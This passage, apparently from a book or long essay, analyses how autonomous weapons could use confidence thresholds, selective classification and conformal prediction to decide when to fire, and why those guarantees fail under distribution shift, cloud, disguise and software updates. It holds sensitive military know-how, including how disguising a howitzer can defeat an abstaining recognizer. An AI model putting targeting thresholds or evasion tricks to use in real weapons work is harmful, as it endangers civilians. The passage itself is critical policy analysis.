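The design handles uncertain identification by comparing the certainty value that the sensors attach to each object's class with a threshold set before the mission. Once an object passes the threshold, the rest of the check treats its identity as a fact, however narrowly it passed. Arkin's team assumed that engineers would eventually build recognizers with accurate certainty values, and both demonstrations begin with a correctly identified enemy. If a recognizer misidentified a crane as a howitzer with high certainty,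 the governor would still protect the hospital next door, but it wouldn't protect the crane driver. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the Pentagon planned to use the design.

### Programming doubt

Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, discuss in *Out of the Loop* (2013) how such a threshold might satisfy the legal rule that an attacker in doubt must presume a person is a civilian. They suggest that software could assign values to what the sensors detect. A small body, which might be a child's, would lower the probability that the target is lawful, and a person firing a weapon would raise it. An unmanned weapon could also reduce doubt by waiting until somebody shoots at it, since it has no crew to protect.

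The developer could fix the threshold permanently, in which case commanders should use the weapon only where that threshold is reasonable. Other weapons might let a commander adjust it before launch or by radio during the mission, for instance after a report that displaced civilians have entered the area. In time, the software might adjust the threshold itself, setting it lower for vehicles driving towards friendly troops than for vehicles driving away.

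Schmitt and Thurnher also think a weapon may be allowed to attack with more doubt about the target on a "hot" battlefield than in a quiet area. That makes sense if a missed target would do more damage there. But a hot battlefield probably also has more howitzers per civilian vehicle, which raises the probability that a declaration is right. If the software accounts for this base rate and the commander also lowers the threshold because the enemy is active, the same fact counts twice.

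### Chow's rule and selective classification

The standard rule for abstaining, Chow's rule, dates from 1957. Let a wrong declaration cost 1, a right one nothing, and an abstention *c*. To keep the average cost as low as possible, the software should

declare the most probable class if its probability is above 1 − *c*, and otherwise abstain.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two classes with *c* = 0.2. Applied to the drone, the recognizer declares a howitzer when the probability of one is above 80 percent, declares a civilian vehicle when that probability is below 20 percent, and abstains in between. The 80 percent threshold is the same as in the howitzer example at a cost ratio of 4 to 1, where holding fire gives up one-fifth of the difference between the worst result and the best. The weapon holds fire both when it declares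 a civilian vehicle and when it abstains, but only the abstentions are worth sending to an operator.

Chow's rule requires true probabilities, and a recognizer has only scores. Selective classification therefore puts the threshold on the score and measures what happens. For an object *x* with score *g*(*x*) and a threshold *t*:

- the software declares its best class if *g*(*x*) ≥ *t*, and otherwise abstains
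- coverage = objects with *g*(*x*) ≥ *t* / all objects
- selective error = wrong declarations with *g*(*x*) ≥ *t* / all declarations with *g*(*x*) ≥ *t*

Raising the threshold usually lowers both the error and the coverage. Take the howitzer recognizer on open ground at long range, where it declared 85 of 100 howitzers and 40 of 2,000 civilian vehicles to be howitzers. The scores are invented, and coverage here means the share of those 125 declarations that the weapon acts on:

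| Hold fire below | Howitzers engaged | Civilian vehicles engaged | Coverage | Selective error | Total at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no threshold | 85 | 40 | 100% | 32% | −75 |
| 0.7 | 75 | 20 | 76% | 21% | −5 |
| 0.8 | 68 | 12 | 64% | 15% | +20 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 5 | 44% | 9% | +30 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 2 | 26% | 6% | +22 |

This is the best argument for abstention. A written order that doesn't use scores can only accept or refuse the whole cell, and accepting it loses 75 points. A threshold of 0.9 accepts only the clear cases and gains 30 points.

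Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the total from 30 to 20, even though 85 percent of all engagements at 0.8 are right and the requirement is 80 percent. As in the Lavender example, the cases that the lower threshold adds, here 18 howitzers and 7 civilian vehicles, are worse than the average.

If the confidence scores were perfect, every correct declaration would rank above every wrong one, and the weapon could engage all 85 howitzers and no civilian vehicles. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, analyse why real software falls short. Some images are ambiguous, some recognizers are too weak, test sets are small and conditions change. The scores may also rank objects in the wrong order. Engineers often rescale overconfident scores to correct them, but this rarely helps with abstention. If a crane scores higher than a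 real howitzer, it normally still does so after rescaling, so any threshold that permits engaging the howitzer also permits engaging the crane.

Testers can attach a guarantee to the threshold. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes the usual method, in which testers list candidate thresholds in advance, calculate an upper confidence limit on the error above each one, and adjust for having tried several. With ten candidates, the adjustment raises the number of error-free cases needed above each threshold to show an error rate below 1 percent from about 300 to about 530.

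### Sets of classes instead of a single answer

Conformal prediction doesn't force the recognizer to choose one class. It produces a set of plausible classes, and a weapon could hold fire unless the set contains only targets. To decide which classes belong in the set, testers use calibration images, whose true classes they know. For each image they calculate the misfit, which in the simplest version is 1 minus the score of the true class. With *n* images and a permitted miss rate of *α*, they sort the misfits from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Call it *q*. For a new object:

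set = all classes *y* for which 1 − score(*y*) ≤ *q*

The guarantee is that

P(the set contains the true class) ≥ 1 − *α*

With 99 images and *α* = 5 percent, *q* is the 95th smallest misfit. If the new object comes from the same source as the calibration images, its misfit is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to theirs, so it has a 95 percent chance of being no larger than *q*. This holds even for a poor recognizer, although its sets are larger.

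Suppose *q* is 0.7, so that the set includes every class with a score of at least 0.3. An object that scores 0.55 for howitzer, 0.40 for crane and 0.05 for bus gets the set {howitzer, crane}, and the weapon holds fire. An object that scores 0.2 for each of five classes gets an empty set. If the rule were "hold fire if the set contains a civilian class", the weapon would attack this object, because an empty set contains no civilian class. The rule has to require that the set contain at least one target class and no non-target classes.

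Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, applied prediction sets to radar images of targets. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, tested the method on frames from drone videos showing seven kinds of event, such as fires, floods and traffic collisions. He had only 261 calibration images and aimed for 90 percent coverage, meaning that 90 percent of the sets would contain the true class. Over 50 random divisions of the data, the simplest version averaged 89 to 91 percent coverage, depending on the network, with 1.6 to 1.8 classes per set. More cautious versions reached 93 to 95 percent with 2.3 to 2.8 classes per set. The sets also made sense; for example, a picture of a collision in fiery light got both "fire" and "traffic collision".

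But an army calibrates its weapon once, so it can't rely on an average over 50 attempts. In one split of the data, coverage was only 83 percent, although chance among the 112 test images may explain part of that gap.

Coverage of 95 percent protects civilians less than it seems to, even if it holds exactly. Among 100 howitzers and 2,000 civilian vehicles, the prediction sets may omit the true class for 105 objects. In the worst case, all 105 are civilian vehicles with the set {howitzer}. Even if the weapon also engaged all 100 howitzers, more than half of its engagements would be mistakes. Guaranteeing that 80 percent of engagements are correct would require about 99 percent coverage.

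### What an average of 95 percent can hide

Suppose 90 percent of the calibration objects are on open ground and 10 percent are in villages. The sets contain the true class 98 percent of the time on open ground and 68 percent of the time in villages. The average is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68 = 95 percent, so the guarantee holds even though nearly one in three sets in villages leaves out the true class. The average also depends on the mix of conditions, and it falls to 83 percent if half of the objects are in villages.

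The recognizer's users would prefer a guarantee for each condition separately:

P(the set contains the true class, given condition *x*) ≥ 1 − *α*, for every *x*

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) show in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can give a useful guarantee on the error rate for one exact combination of conditions without further assumptions. Conditions such as range and viewing angle vary continuously, so the calibration images almost never include the present combination. Unless one assumes that similar conditions give similar results, no finite test can rule out that the recognizer fails at exactly this range and angle. The only prediction sets that are safe against every such possibility contain practically every class, and a weapon that used them would almost never fire.

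A seemingly more modest goal is to guarantee coverage only for large groups, such as 95 percent for every group that makes up at least a tenth of all objects, whatever the group is. One way to achieve this is to raise average coverage to 99.5 percent, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would amount to at most 5 percent of it. This makes the prediction sets much larger, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better without assumptions.

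Guarantees are easier to obtain for groups defined in advance. Testers can calibrate separately for villages and open ground, or for civilian vehicles alone. Each group then needs its own images, at least 19 for 95 percent coverage and 99 for 99 percent. With fewer images, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the set has to contain every class. At 99 percent, the recognizer would therefore abstain on everything at long range in villages, where testers had only 40 trials, and on everything in snow, where they had 30. This is useful because a lack of data automatically leads to holding fire. But 120 cells would need nearly 12,000 images at 99 percent coverage, and the weapon still has to identify which cell it is in.

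If the weapon can't tell which group an image belongs to, engineers can use the worst group's threshold for every image. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this on mixtures of 26 image domains. In some mixtures, ordinary conformal prediction included the correct label less often than required. The worst-group threshold met the requirement in every mixture, but exceeded it by a wide margin. A weapon using that threshold would often refuse to fire needlessly.

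*Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) reports a method designed for regional differences. For satellite images of 62 kinds of place, the method aimed to produce sets of possible classes that included the correct one 90 percent of the time, and it achieved 88.6 percent overall. The rate was near or above the target in Africa, the Americas and Oceania, but lower in Asia and Europe. The typical set contained seven classes. A list of seven may help an analyst search an image archive, but a weapon could hardly ever fire on the basis of one.

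### When the weapon leaves the conditions of the test

All these guarantees assume that the objects in the field resemble those in the calibration images and come in the same proportions. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in the proportions is enough to break the guarantee, even if each type of object looks the same as before. A weapon could face such a change on a market day, when more civilians are present.

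*Available Guardrails* (2026) measures how many answers are lost when a threshold is repaired, using text requests to software instead of images. When requests that the software wasn't built to handle rose to 30 percent of the total, only 75 percent of its accepted answers were right. Adjusting for the exact new proportions restored this to 93.5 percent, but the software then answered fewer than half of the requests. A change is worse when the inputs look the same but the right answers differ, as when an enemy starts to move howitzers under crane tarpaulins. When 10 percent of answers had changed in this way, recalibration made the software abstain on everything. Monitoring was also slow, with only about an 11 percent chance of detecting a 2.5 percent change after 2,000 checks.

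Changes in appearance can make the scores themselves useless. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image-recognition models on satellite and aerial scenes, then added simulated cloud, blur and sensor noise at five levels. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Condition | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |
| Cloud | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |

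Accuracy on clean images was 84 percent. The heaviest cloud covers the whole picture, and nobody could recognize much through it, so the loss of accuracy is partly unavoidable. The loss would do little harm if confidence fell too, because the models would then abstain, but nearly all of them became overconfident. For models pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 3 percentage points on clean images to 40 under level-3 cloud. For those pretrained on ordinary photographs, it grew from about 4 to 24.

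Lehmann and colleagues also let the models abstain on the tenth of images with the lowest confidence. On clean images, this made the remaining answers more accurate. As conditions got worse, the benefit shrank to zero, and for a few models abstaining slightly reduced accuracy. Rescaling the scores on clean images beforehand left the 40-point gap unchanged. The test used landscape images with simulated damage, and the team trained only a simple final layer on top of each model. A recognizer with every layer trained on cloudy pictures of vehicles might do better. But the results contradict the hope that software will generally detect when its answers are unreliable.

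Shaya's radar experiments raise the same worry but don't settle it. He says a gap in the reference library produces a "confident identification" of the wrong vehicle, but he counted the labels the recognizer assigned, not their scores, so a threshold might have stopped some of those errors.

His rule of calling in an analyst when the gap in viewing angle is large doesn't depend on the recognizer's confidence, but it needs a threshold too. The recognizer gave a library vehicle's name to 26 percent of the images of vehicles missing from its library when the gap was 15 degrees, 69 percent when it was 30, and nearly 90 percent when it was 45. A fixed limit of 15 degrees would also ignore that the same gap can matter much more at some angles than at others. A recognizer trained at 30 degrees was right 71 percent of the time at 45, but one trained at 45 was right only 42 percent of the time at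 60.

An enemy can deliberately change how its equipment looks after the weapon has been calibrated. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that training on deliberately altered images gives smaller, more informative prediction sets, but engineers have to guess which alterations to train on. Abstention also gives the enemy an easy defence. A crew that knows the weapon holds fire below 0.9 can protect its howitzer just by making it look odd, perhaps with a tarpaulin and some fuel drums, without having to make it look like a crane. The attacker may then lower the threshold so that the weapon fires on disguised howitzers again, which puts the drivers of real cranes at greater risk.

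### Who sets the number

Someone has to choose the confidence threshold, and the best choice depends on how bad hitting a civilian vehicle is compared with how good hitting a howitzer is. In the table of invented scores, the best threshold is 0.8 if the two are weighted equally, 0.9 if hitting a civilian vehicle counts 4 times as much, and 0.95 if it counts 10 times as much. A threshold of 0.8 engages 38 more howitzers and 10 more civilian vehicles than a threshold of 0.95. An engineer who enters 0.8 accepts that trade for every commander who uses the weapon, possibly while thinking of the threshold as a technical setting.

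Schmitt and Thurnher compare the programmed limits to rules of engagement, and say that a commander using the weapon must understand the values inside it as well as its range and blast radius. Ideally, they would let the commander adjust those values. They also warn that using the weapon becomes less reasonable the longer ago the values were last set, because civilian life in the area may have changed. They expect high thresholds, since no one is there to catch a mistake. But the officers who described Lavender said that the army lowered its threshold on days when targets ran out.

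The threshold is a permission because it authorizes an attack on every object that scores above it. Like other short permissions, it doesn't account for changing conditions. With a limit of 0.9, 91 percent of engagements may be correct on open ground and far fewer in a village, so a careful commander would want a separate threshold for each condition. Setting those thresholds requires the table of error rates that the simple order was meant to replace.

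A software update can also change what a threshold permits without a new order. Suppose an update raises every score between 0.8 and 0.9 to just above 0.9 without changing how the objects rank. The threshold is still 0.9, but on open ground at long range the weapon now engages 68 howitzers and 12 civilian vehicles instead of 50 and 5. An order could guard against this by naming the software version along with the threshold, and by stating how many civilian vehicles the recognizer classified as howitzers at that setting, and in how many trials.
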